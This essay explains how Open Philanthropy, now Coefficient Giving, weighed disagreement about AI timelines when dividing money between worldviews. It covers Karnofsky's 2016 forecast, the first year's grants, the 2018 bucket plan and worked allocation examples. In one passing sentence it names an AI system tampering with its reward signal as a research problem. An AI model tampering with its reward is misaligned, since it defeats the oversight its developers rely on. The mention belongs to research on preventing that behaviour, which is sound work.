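# How Open Philanthropy's Worldview Buckets Handled Disagreement About AI Timelines

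## The foundation, its budgets and two ways to handle a disagreement about AI timelines

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a philanthropic funder and adviser in San Francisco. Its staff research causes, choose grants and advise donors on how to divide money between fields as different as malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They directed more than $4 billion between 2014 and the name change, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

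Open Philanthropy divides its money between "worldviews", broad outlooks on what matters and how to do good, and judges each worldview's share by that worldview's own standards instead of ranking all possible grants on one scale. It adopted this method, called worldview diversification, for disagreements such as how much a chicken's suffering counts next to a human's. Disagreements about when AI will transform the world look similar at first, because informed people's estimates differ by decades and a grant that makes sense on one estimate can be nearly worthless on another. A funder could give each camp a budget, or it could put a probability on each date and fund whatever does the most good on average. Both methods can produce much the same grants, so an outsider cannot easily tell which one a foundation used.

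### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

Cari Tuna, then a newspaper reporter, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. They meant to give away the vast majority of their wealth (Moskovitz and Tuna, *Our Story*). While looking for advice, they met the staff of GiveWell, which recommends charities with strong evidence behind them, mostly in global health. The meeting led to GiveWell Labs, a joint project that could look into any cause anywhere. The project was renamed the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019 (Coefficient Giving, *Our History*). It separated from GiveWell in June 2017, but Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and GiveWell's chief executive sits on Coefficient Giving's (GiveWell, 2017).

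Good Ventures has no staff of its own. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked primarily as "outsourced staff" for the couple's foundation (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). Other donors have since joined, and they supplied more than $200 million in 2025, Tuna said in an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The organisation directed over $1 billion in total that year, according to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so most of the money still came from the couple.

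Tuna and Moskovitz also make the final decision on how to divide it. In a January 2018 update on its budgeting, Open Philanthropy said that staff would write down their preferred allocations and argue over the differences, and then the funders of Good Ventures would "make the final call". They used that power when *An update from Good Ventures* announced that the couple's foundation would leave a handful of sub-causes, worth less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and would by default stop expanding into new causes for the time being. So a change in the budget may come from a staff calculation, a revised opinion about worldviews, or what Tuna and Moskovitz want to support.

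### The terms

Most of the vocabulary dates from 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who left in 2024, defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He also gave a more concrete definition, which any one of several developments would satisfy. It would be enough for AI systems to do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It would also be enough for them to perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. Finally, a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself. AI could meet these definitions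 without thinking like a person or matching people at everything.

Readers tended to picture a smaller change than Open Philanthropy meant by "transformative AI". Luke Muehlhauser tried to correct this in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* by charting six measures of human empowerment and wellbeing across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

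An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. People often give only the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not, which leaves out how uncertain they are. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI soon. His median at the time was 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he also put a 10% chance on arrival within about a year and another 10% on arrival more than 25 years away. The essay's own distribution, for transformative AI, had a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. Two people with medians eight years apart may therefore have distributions that mostly overlap, and a single person may have reason to fund work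 for both early and late arrival.

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A grant with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. Comparing options this way requires a common unit, here lives. A funder that maximises expected value gives its next dollar to whichever option adds the most in that unit.

Open Philanthropy uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) allowed such a set to mix beliefs about facts, morality and method. A bucket is a share of capital assigned to one worldview. Under the plan Open Philanthropy described in 2018, each bucket would have its own standard for grants and its own way of deciding whether to spend now or save. A grant would have to beat only the alternatives in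 its own bucket.

### Agents or probabilities

The 2018 update described the choice in general terms. Worldviews could be modeled as separate "agents" with fundamentally different goals, who could make deals with each other over money. They could also be modeled as different empirical beliefs, each assigned a probability and used to compute an expected value. Open Philanthropy left open how far each model was appropriate.

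The case for using probabilities looks strong when the disagreement is about timelines. Suppose two people both want to prevent an AI catastrophe and disagree only about whether the danger will come in 2030 or 2050. They already share a unit, the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, and they will eventually learn which of them was closer. By contrast, no future observation will settle how many chickens are worth one human, and people who disagree about that may not accept any common unit. That difficulty was a large part of the argument for buckets, and it mostly disappears when the dispute is about a date.

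Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification*, a short version of the 2016 essay for general readers, objected to comparing worldviews by expected value because any probabilities would be "fairly arbitrary" and modest changes to them could reverse the conclusion. The same objection applies to timeline forecasts. Some disagreements about dates are also disagreements about method. Someone who distrusts all long-range technological forecasting may have no rival date to offer, and turning that distrust into one more probability to average assumes that averaging is a sound way to decide. Open Philanthropy made this point about people who doubt speculation on the long-term future, and called the expected-value treatment of their doubt "question-begging".

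So a timeline view could in principle qualify as a worldview, but the foundation has never listed one among its main worldviews. The three it found most salient in 2018 differed over future generations and animals. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists the four that guide it now as global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. People who share any of these worldviews can still disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who cares mainly about the far future may expect it in five years or in eighty. A person who cares only about people alive today has a strong reason to worry about it if it is five years away and a weaker one if it is eighty years away.

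### Why the date matters to a funder

Some projects need years before they do any good. *Broad Timelines* lists founding a research field, building a movement, completing a PhD and climbing the ranks of a government, and estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact. Ideally, such projects should produce results before transformative AI arrives, because its arrival is likely to disrupt any still under way. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) similarly argues that outreach to school and college students, support for candidates for junior political office and the growth of an AI safety community in China are worth more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 or 2045 than if that happens by the end of 2027. It considers detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques most valuable if full automation comes by the end of 2027.

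Forethought multiplies the probability of each scenario by the "leverage" a person or funder would have in it, meaning the good they could do if it came about. It roughly estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027, mainly because an early and sudden transition carries more risk of extreme concentration of power. Early scenarios then deserve priority only from people who can reduce the risk of takeover by correspondingly more in them. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers can, but is more doubtful about funders, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years. Short timelines may therefore be a stronger reason for a researcher to hurry than for a foundation to concentrate on the early scenarios.

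The date also affects how fast to spend. Invested money earns returns, but it is of little use if it is still unspent after the critical period. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled this trade-off and tentatively concluded that funders of AI risk work should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated the actual rate at no more than 3%. AI timelines can also affect budgets unrelated to AI. In a July 2026 post about global health, Coefficient Giving named rapid AI progress as a secondary reason why it and Good Ventures were spending faster.

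Finally, timing influences how AI ranks against other dangers. If transformative AI were certainly a century off, most of the useful work on it could wait behind work on pandemics, which could start in any year. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. Without that belief, he wrote, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area, but the foundation would not have given it such high priority.

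### A portfolio of two projects

A small invented example shows how the two methods differ. A foundation can fund projects that pay off only if AI comes soon and projects that pay off only if it comes late. It believes AI will come soon with probability *p*, and it gives a share *x* of its budget to the early projects and the rest to the late ones. Returns diminish, so that four times the money does twice the good. The expected value of the whole portfolio is then

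*p*√*x* + (1 − *p*)√(1 − *x*).

The total is highest when the last dollar does equal expected good on both sides. If it did more on one side, moving a dollar there would be an improvement. The last dollar adds *p*/(2√*x*) to the early projects and (1 − *p*)/(2√(1 − *x*)) to the late ones, and setting these equal gives

*x* = *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

A foundation that used buckets might instead give each timeline view a share equal to its credence, the degree of belief it holds in that view. Or it might split the money evenly and leave it there. Suppose new evidence raises the probability of early AI from 40% to 70%. The early projects then receive these shares:

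| Method | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | 31% | 84% |
| Buckets sized by credence | 40% | 70% |
| Fixed equal buckets | 50% | 50% |

The foundation funds both kinds of project under all three methods, before and after the news. Diminishing returns alone would lead a funder that only maximises expected value to spread its money, so a mixed portfolio does not by itself show that the funder used buckets.

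The exact percentages are not much better as evidence, because they depend on assumptions an outsider seldom knows. Karnofsky guessed that for causes such as AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice the good, which means returns diminish faster than the square root implies. With that figure, the best shares become 36% and 77%, closer to the credences. If good rises with the logarithm of money, the best share equals the credence and the first two rows of the table become identical. The best share also depends on the stakes. A foundation that thinks early and late AI equally likely, but values success in the late case 50% more, will put 31% into early projects. So will a foundation that gives early AI a 40% chance and values both cases equally.

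The choice of method also makes little difference at first. At *p* = 0.4, the credence-sized buckets achieve over 99% of the best possible expected value, and the equal buckets about 98%. A foundation loses more if it doesn't adjust its allocation when the probability changes. If it kept 31% in early projects after the probability rose to 70%, it would forgo about 16% of the value then available.

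### Three tests

The difference lies in how people make and revise the decisions, and three questions bring it out.

1. Does a timeline view own a budget?
2. Does that budget have its own measure of success?
3. When the evidence about timelines shifts, does money move through a shared calculation or through a decision to reset the shares?

To pass the first test, a budget must be set aside for a particular belief about when transformative AI will arrive, so that the people spending it can act on that belief without first persuading those who reject it. A budget for AI safety is not enough, because people who expect transformative AI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2060 can both apply to it, and the officer in charge may use probabilities to weigh their proposals against each other. A bucket for the long-term future is not enough either, because it belongs to a moral outlook that is compatible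 with any date.

The second test is how such a pot would judge grants. In the example, the manager of a true "late AI" bucket would judge grants by the good they do if AI comes late, without discounting them for the chance that it comes early. A manager inside a shared expected-value system would apply that discount to every grant. Comparing the value of the last dollar spent on each kind of project is a sign of the shared system. With credence-sized buckets at *p* = 0.4, the last dollar in the late bucket has an expected value about 22% higher than the last dollar in the early one. A funder with a common measure would move money until that gap closed. Under separate measures the gap can last indefinitely, and this isn't a mistake by the logic of buckets.

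A shift in spending can't settle the third test, because both the maximiser and the credence-sized buckets move money towards early projects when the probability rises. They differ in how the shift happens. Under a shared calculation, someone enters new probabilities, the estimated value of many grants changes, and spending follows even though nobody has reconsidered how much each camp deserves. With buckets, the shares stay the same until the people with authority over them, ultimately Tuna and Moskovitz, choose new ones. Grant totals are not enough to tell which of these happened, so without a public memo, a published model or a funder's own account of the decision, the answer is unknown.

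## The 2016 essay on worldview diversification and the decision to prioritise AI risk

In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky announced that risks from advanced AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year, and gave a rough forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. In December he published an essay on worldview diversification, Open Philanthropy's practice of backing several worldviews. He mentioned AI risk there as one cause among several, but did not discuss when transformative AI might arrive.

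### The 10% figure

Karnofsky estimated the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by about 2036) as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident a maximally thorough investigation would yield an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident it would yield at least 1%.

Both numbers are lower limits, and Karnofsky gave no median and no probabilities for later decades. A lower limit can show that a cause deserves attention, but it doesn't determine how to divide money between early and late scenarios. "At least 10%" is compatible with both a 10% and a 40% chance of early AI. In the earlier example of two projects, a funder that maximises expected value puts about 1% of its money into early projects if the chance is 10%, and 31% if it is 40%.

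Karnofsky gave surveys and trends little weight in his estimate. In a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, AI researchers gave a median year of 2024 and a mean of 2034 for a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Karnofsky considered this a stricter standard than transformative AI, but he suspected that the researchers had answered without much thought. He also thought that comparisons between computers and the processing power of the brain had little bearing on what AI would be able to do.

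He relied more on long conversations with three technical advisers: Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. They had been listing "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but machines could not yet. It was not clear that the list was long. Many of the problems seemed as if they might be solved by extending deep learning, the method behind then-recent advances in image recognition, speech recognition and the game of Go. None clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the views of the people working on the list suggested a chance of 10% or more within 20 years.

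This was weak evidence for an outsider. The advisers were Karnofsky's friends, early in their careers and not a representative sample, and he had not published the list. He acknowledged that readers had little reason to find the forecast highly convincing. He defended it by saying the investigation could have produced a lower number, for instance if the open problems had been more numerous and varied. He also gave a chance of 5% or less to some developments that might look just as likely to someone who had not investigated them, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

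Karnofsky wanted to distinguish his argument from "Pascal's mugging", in which a huge possible payoff is supposed to justify acting on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate. He had rejected such arguments about AI in the past. He now separated probabilities based on guesswork from those based on an investigation that would be hard to improve on, and thought his forecast was closer to the second kind. In December he objected that most of the numbers in an expected-value comparison of worldviews were too poorly grounded to rely on. He evidently trusted a forecast about AI more than a probability that chickens matter a tenth as much as people.

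### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy chose causes by how much was at stake, how little attention others were paying, and how likely more work was to help. The forecast supported the first and third criteria.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky assessed the importance of AI risk by weighing stakes against probability. Someone could misuse transformative AI, or it could cause a catastrophic accident by pursuing a goal its designers had not intended. He judged the stakes to be so much higher than in any US policy issue the organisation had studied that they more than made up for the discount from a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years". He said explicitly that he was using an expected-value framework. He also considered a 20-year timeframe urgent, because philanthropy often works by helping fields and institutions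 to grow, which is slow.

Tractability had long been his main doubt. He used to think AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that earlier technical work would probably be irrelevant. That objection is much weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. He had also come to think that some technical problems were worth working on regardless of when it arrived, such as preventing an AI system trained with rewards from tampering with its reward signal.

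The argument that AI risk was neglected hardly depended on AI timelines. Few organisations worked on the problem, and their staff had little overlap with mainstream AI research. Elon Musk had funded a grant programme on AI risk but was now focusing on OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

The forecast came late in Karnofsky's shift towards prioritising AI risk. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal essay from September 2016, he recalled first hearing about the danger in 2007 from people who introduced him to the views of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to give powerful AI systems safe goals. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments, so he assumed that experts had good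 replies and weren't bothering to make them. By 2012 he thought he knew one such reply, which was that future AI systems might be "tools" that people consult rather than "agents" that act in pursuit of goals.

Karnofsky changed his mind mainly because AI researchers didn't offer the rebuttals he had expected. He had thought they would ignore or dismiss Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which made a case similar to MIRI's, but it attracted a great deal of favourable attention, and he found the criticisms unconvincing. He saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico strengthened his new view, and by early 2015 he had concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

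Karnofsky mentions timelines in only one sentence of his account of this change. He wrote that during 2015 he also "significantly changed my mind about how soon" to expect transformative AI, one of several developments that made the cause more appealing. He did not say what he had believed before. *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), his summary of the essay for the organisation's blog, does not mention timelines. It seems that the lack of counterarguments persuaded him that the risk was real, and that his changed forecast then helped to make it a higher priority.

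### The first year's grants

Karnofsky described AI as a larger "bet" than any other focus area for 2016, but mainly a bet of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Grant totals did not reflect this priority. *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* reports that the organisation recommended over $100 million that year, as well as $50 million for GiveWell's top charities. AI received about $11 million, less than biosecurity (just over $21 million), criminal justice reform (about $20 million) or farm animal welfare (about $15 million).

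The largest AI grant, $5.56 million, helped start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Karnofsky preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios over work that depended on a precise prediction, and he particularly wanted more technically trained people to study the risks. A new research centre suits that aim, and although it takes years to produce results, a 20-year horizon left time for that.

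Open Philanthropy staff considered a timeline scenario directly when deciding on a grant to MIRI. They asked technical advisers and outside academics to review MIRI's theoretical research. The advisers strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. They also had doubts that did not depend on the date, and the reviewers found most of the work unimpressive. Staff decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years but still gave $500,000, partly because they were unsure of their own assessment and partly because MIRI had recognised the problem early and might attract more researchers to it. The manager of a budget reserved for early AI would have had little reason to fund this research, but Open Philanthropy treated early arrival as one of several scenarios relevant to a single decision.

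### The definition of a worldview

In December, Karnofsky described the debatable beliefs that make up a worldview as "perhaps impossible to evaluate". He wrote that uncertainty about them could be empirical, normative (about morality) or methodological (about how to handle uncertainty itself), and that the three were sometimes very hard to separate.

In one of his examples, two people have the same moral views but different worldviews, only because they differ on method. Both accept total utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, and agree that most of what matters lies in the far future. One funds work on global catastrophic risks. The other thinks nobody can predict the effects of such work and that the right response is to do measurable good now.

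A belief that transformative AI will arrive within ten years could qualify as a worldview. But it can be checked after ten years, so it fits the words "impossible to evaluate" less well than a refusal to act on any long-range forecast. Karnofsky used neither as an example. The worldviews he described favoured charities for the global poor, farm animal welfare or the reduction of global catastrophic risks.

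### The case for backing only the best guess

Karnofsky began with a case against diversifying. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to persuade companies to give up eggs from caged hens spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life, or one cent per year.

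Someone who values a year of a hen's life as highly as a year of a person's should therefore think the campaigns are 10,000 times as cost-effective. Someone who values the human year 100 times as much should still think the campaigns are 100 times as cost-effective, and someone who gives hens no moral weight should think they are worthless. It would be a coincidence if the correct values made the two kinds of giving about equally good. One worldview is therefore probably far better than the others, and even a small chance of being right may be enough to justify backing only that worldview, because a 1% chance of a 10,000-fold advantage is worth a 100-fold advantage on average.

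Karnofsky accepted the attitude to risk behind this argument, because a foundation that does no good suffers no extra penalty comparable to an investor's ruin. But he doubted that one worldview had so large an advantage. Every worldview had intelligent opponents who knew the arguments for it, and he distrusted any single way of modeling expected value, so he thought the plausible worldviews were "in the same ballpark". He admitted that this kind of uncertainty was difficult to model formally, yet the arithmetic that followed depended on it.

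### Ten worldviews and diminishing returns

The other condition for diversifying was that returns diminish strongly. Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, and that spending ten times as much might do only twice as much good.

Karnofsky imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. A certain sum does five units of good when spent on the best worldview and one unit when spent on any other. Because returns diminish, spending ten times that sum on one worldview does only twice as much good. A funder with ten times the sum would therefore achieve 2 × 5 = 10 units by spending it all on the best worldview, but 5 + 9 = 14 units, or 40% more, by dividing it equally among the ten.

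If the best worldview is *k* times as good as the others, giving it all the money yields 2*k* units and equal shares yield *k* + 9, so concentrating does more good only when *k* is above 9. An unequal split does more good than equal shares, and the last column below shows the best one, assuming that ten times the money does twice the good at every scale.

| Advantage of the best worldview | All money on the best | Equal shares | Best possible split |
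|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 10 | 14 | 15.7, with 53% of the money on the best |
| 9 times | 18 | 18 | 22.6, with 72% on the best |
| 100 times | 200 | 109 | 201.7, with 99% on the best |

Karnofsky acknowledged that if one worldview's opportunities are better by orders of magnitude, the difference probably outweighs diminishing returns. If one worldview has a 100-fold advantage, the other nine together receive about 1% of the money. This argument for diversifying therefore works only for someone who already accepts that the worldviews are roughly comparable.

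In a second version, he allowed for mistakes in the estimates by supposing that one unknown worldview of the ten is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. Equal shares then produce at least 1,008 units, while giving all the money to the apparent best produces about 208 on average. The gap is so large because any of the ten could be the valuable one. The apparent best's fivefold advantage nearly disappears, since its expected value is 104 units before the money is multiplied and each of the others has almost 101.

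The same reasoning can justify funding projects for both early and late AI, as in the earlier example, without giving either scenario its own budget.

### Fairness and flexibility

Karnofsky also offered an argument that doesn't require a common scale. He imagined worldviews as people whose values would still differ however much they learned. They negotiate behind a "veil of ignorance", an idea he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, before they know how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the rest will give some of the money to the others' causes, up to the point where returns diminish.

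With the same figures, suppose ten people each have a one in ten chance of receiving all the money. Without an agreement, the winner achieves two units of good by their own standard and the others achieve none, so each person's expected result is 0.2 units. If they agree to share the money equally, each person achieves one unit whoever wins. The winner achieves half as much as they would have without the agreement, but each person's expected result before the draw is five times as high.

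Open Philanthropy's later choice between treating worldviews as "agents" and as "empirical beliefs" comes from these two arguments. The fairness argument is harder to apply when people disagree only about when AI will arrive, because they have no conflicting values to protect.

A third argument, option value, does apply to timelines. Karnofsky expected his views on worldviews to change, and hiring staff and learning about several causes would let the organisation expand quickly in whichever later looked strongest. A funder that knows researchers working on both early and late AI scenarios can likewise respond faster when forecasts change. He added that a foundation with experience of several worldviews can advise more donors, and that one backing several long shots can learn more from its record. He thought work on AI risk more likely than not to have no impact, so he could learn little about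 his judgement from its failure alone. If ten very different long shots all failed, he would have some evidence that he was doing something wrong.

Fixed shares can also waste money. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argued that the simple version implies inconsistent relative values and misses a Pareto improvement, a change that makes one side better off and nobody worse off. To take an invented case, suppose $1 million can help 1,000 people or 100,000 hens this year, and 1,000 people or 300,000 hens next year. A foundation with equal fixed budgets could move $1 million from hens to people this year and move it back next year. It would help just as many people and 200,000 more hens. The criticism applies to rigid budgets, which Karnofsky's essay did not call for. He said diversification need not mean equal shares and left the division open.

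### Timelines and budgets at the end of 2016

In 2016, Open Philanthropy did not set a separate budget for any timeline view or fixed shares for the broader worldviews. Karnofsky wrote that staff tended to fund each cause until returns diminished strongly or the money could clearly do more elsewhere. The organisation had enough money for every grant that met its standards, so it did not yet have to decide how much to give each worldview. The AI programme was open to researchers whatever their AI timelines.

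Open Philanthropy had no separate measure of success for early or late AI. Staff judged grants partly by the standards of their cause and partly by rough comparison with giving cash directly to poor people. Where that comparison was impossible, they asked questions such as whether a grant would substantially strengthen the people and organisations working on the cause. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs Later 2016 Update* (2016), Open Philanthropy also compared expected value across causes, and tentatively guessed that the last dollar it would give from its available capital would do more good than a donation to GiveWell's top charities at the time.

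The third test, how money moves when the evidence about timelines shifts, is harder to apply. When Karnofsky changed his mind in 2015, he judged the cause more appealing, without any reset of funding shares. That is closer to using a probability than to using buckets, but he published no formula linking the forecast to a sum of money, so it is unknown how much more or less AI would have received if he had settled on 5% or 30%.

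Karnofsky expected the question of how to divide resources among worldviews to become more pressing as the organisation grew. In his plans for 2017, he said he wanted to publish better-developed views on that question and on which worldviews were most plausible. His examples, none of which depended on a date for transformative AI, were philanthropy focused on people alive today, on animals alive today and on global catastrophic risks.

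## The 2018 plan to divide money into buckets

Open Philanthropy's "Update on Cause Prioritization", published in January 2018, took up a question Karnofsky had left open in 2016, which was how much money each worldview should get. Karnofsky wrote it partly on the organisation's behalf and partly to give his own opinions. He called the approach tentative and the framework far from fully developed. Staff thought it much easier to increase a cause's budget than to cut it, so they wanted a plan before giving rose towards its peak, which could be ten or more years away.

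### Three worldviews from two disagreements

One disagreement was about the moral weight of animals. An animal-inclusive view gives the fish, birds and mammals a funder could help at least 1% as much weight as humans, while a human-centric view effectively gives them none.

The other concerned how to value the future. Longtermists judge grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-term outcome for civilisation. Near-termists might count only the good that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years, or they might include future generations but cap their total weight at 10 to 100 times that of everyone alive today.

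Two disagreements produce four combinations. Karnofsky merged the two longtermist ones because he believed both could be judged by the chance that civilisation eventually reaches an enlightened, empowered and robust state. That left a longtermist worldview, a near-termist human-centric one and a near-termist animal-inclusive one. He admitted these were crude simplifications but thought most people fell into one camp or the other on each question.

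He also considered a split between "sequence thinking" and "cluster thinking". The first follows one chain of reasoning to its conclusion, while the second weighs many separate arguments and limits the influence of each. He decided that the three main worldviews raised the most serious problems for budgeting. He did not name AI timelines as a possible split.

Karnofsky was divided about longtermism. He put the chance that humanity could build an extremely large and overwhelmingly good civilisation, if it survived the next few hundred years, at "easily over 10%". He gave similar odds to eventually deciding that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than a count of lives saved today would suggest. But his intuitions favoured people who would exist anyway. Ten percent of a trillion is 100 billion, so in an expected-value calculation a moral view he leaned against would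 outweigh almost every other consideration.

### The trouble with a single scale

Open Philanthropy called the alternative to buckets the "default approach". A funder chooses one unit of good, estimates how much of it grants to each cause would produce, and makes a grant only if it does more good per dollar than the "last dollar", the least valuable dollar the funder expects ever to spend. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's and a 50% chance that they count for nothing, so that a chicken's expected weight is 0.5% of a human's. If the funder could instead help 1,000 people for the same money, it should choose the chickens when the grant would reach 300,000 of them, which counts as much as helping 1,500 people. It should choose the people when the grant would reach only 100,000 chickens, which counts as much as helping 500.

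Karnofsky's first objection was that the result depends on the unit. For example, suppose one moral view values a human as much as 100 chickens, another values a human as much as a million chickens, and a funder finds them equally likely. If value is measured in humans, a chicken is worth about 0.005 humans on average, so one human is worth about 200 chickens. If it is measured in chickens, a human is worth about 500,000 chickens on average. A funder who can help either one human or 1,000 chickens should therefore choose the chickens under the first calculation and the human under the second, although the funder's beliefs are the same in both. Karnofsky found it more natural to measure in humans but knew of no clear principle for choosing. He described worldviews with no agreed conversion between their units as "philosophically incommensurable".

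His second objection was that the default approach begged the question against people who distrust speculative estimates. He also had the practical worry that it would probably commit nearly all the money to one cause. If that cause was animal welfare, Open Philanthropy could hope to influence other philanthropists only through a few small and unusual fields. If it was the long-term future, staff could observe little of their impact, so they would find it hard to learn from results or build a track record.

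These objections are weak when people disagree only about facts. In a footnote, Karnofsky considered someone who ignores animals because they are confident that animals are not conscious. He thought no existing evidence could justify that confidence, and that the default approach would be appropriate for handling the uncertainty. So he preferred using probabilities to creating a separate bucket, even for a fact this hard to establish.

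By that reasoning, disagreements about AI timelines should also be handled with probabilities, unless someone objects to long-range forecasting itself. Karnofsky already counted that objection as one reason to be a near-termist.

### Outlier opportunities

Karnofsky gave another reason for departing from a single scale, which he called the "outlier opportunities" principle. Under this principle, a funder should take an opportunity to do a huge and unusual amount of good by one plausible worldview's standards if it means giving up a modest and ordinary amount of good by another's.

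His example begins with $100 million to divide between campaigns for cage-free eggs and GiveWell's top charities. The campaigns improve 1,000 years of chicken life per dollar, and the charities improve one year of human life for every $500. If a chicken year is worth 0.5% of a human year, the campaigns do as much good per dollar as improving five years of human life, making them 2,500 times as cost-effective as the charities.

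The funder then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve two million years of human life for $1 million. At two years per dollar, it is 1,000 times better than the usual human-centric grant but less than half as good as more cage-free campaigning. Under the default approach, the funder would reject it. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it, since the funder would give up only 1% of its cage-free work.

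The principle could also justify a minimum budget for each worldview. The first money spent on a cause pays for staff who find the best grants and advise other donors, and Karnofsky suggested that this spending might often be an outlier opportunity in itself. Sempere considered the principle inelegant and argued that a funder who valued different kinds of good consistently would not need it.

### The tentative allocations

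Open Philanthropy gave a few rough figures that it expected to guide its giving over the next one to five years, but warned that they could easily change.

| Purpose | Likely recommendation |
|---|---|
| Long-term future | At least 50% of all available capital |
| "Straightforward charity" | About 10% of all available capital |
| Policy | At least $50 million a year for about five years or more |
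| Scientific research | At least $50 million a year for about five years or more |
| Farm animal welfare | A substantial amount, no less than the existing commitment |

The rows can overlap. For example, research on preventing pandemics could count towards both science and the long-term future. The science and policy budgets were meant to help Open Philanthropy attract expert staff and advisers, learn how to judge such grants, and spot opportunities that mattered to any worldview.

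The money for straightforward charity would help people in ways that required no exotic or speculative claims. Karnofsky wanted this bucket even if none of the three worldviews recommended it, though he admitted he could not fully explain why. He tended to trust people more when they made real sacrifices plainly meant to help the less fortunate, and he thought a version of himself who knew less about AI risk would distrust a foundation that made none. Other members of Open Philanthropy's board, including Tuna and Moskovitz, shared the intuition that this giving mattered. Less than 1% seemed clearly too little to him, and more than 50% clearly too much.

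This bucket was already in use. Open Philanthropy split the 10% into 5% of each year's giving and 5% of all available capital. The second half could be spent whenever it would do the most good, and GiveWell could choose to spread it over anywhere from five years to more than 50. It chose a pace near the fast end because it thought the advantages of giving soon outweighed the likely investment returns. After adding the two halves, subtracting other GiveWell-related grants and checking that the change from the previous year was not too large, Open Philanthropy settled on $75 million for the top charities for 2017.

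GiveWell therefore had a say in when to spend a share of the money, and could judge charities by its own standard without having to show that they were better than AI safety research. Nobody had similar control over money for work that assumed advanced AI would arrive early, or for work that assumed it would arrive late.

### Agents or beliefs

Karnofsky left open whether to treat worldviews as agents with different goals or as empirical beliefs with probabilities. If they are like agents, dividing the money evenly is a reasonable start, though he called an even split "blunt and unprincipled". The agents can then improve on it by making deals. If worldviews are beliefs, he expected most of the money to go to longtermism.

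He was unsure how far the worldviews were incommensurable, so he expected to end up somewhere between the two models. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, a shorter version for general readers, presents only the agent model, which treats each bucket as "a different person with different values".

### What would determine the size of a bucket

One of the four considerations Open Philanthropy listed for sizing the buckets was credence, which Karnofsky described as something like the probability that he or a colleague would endorse a worldview after extensive reflection. Each worldview's bucket could be proportional to its credence.

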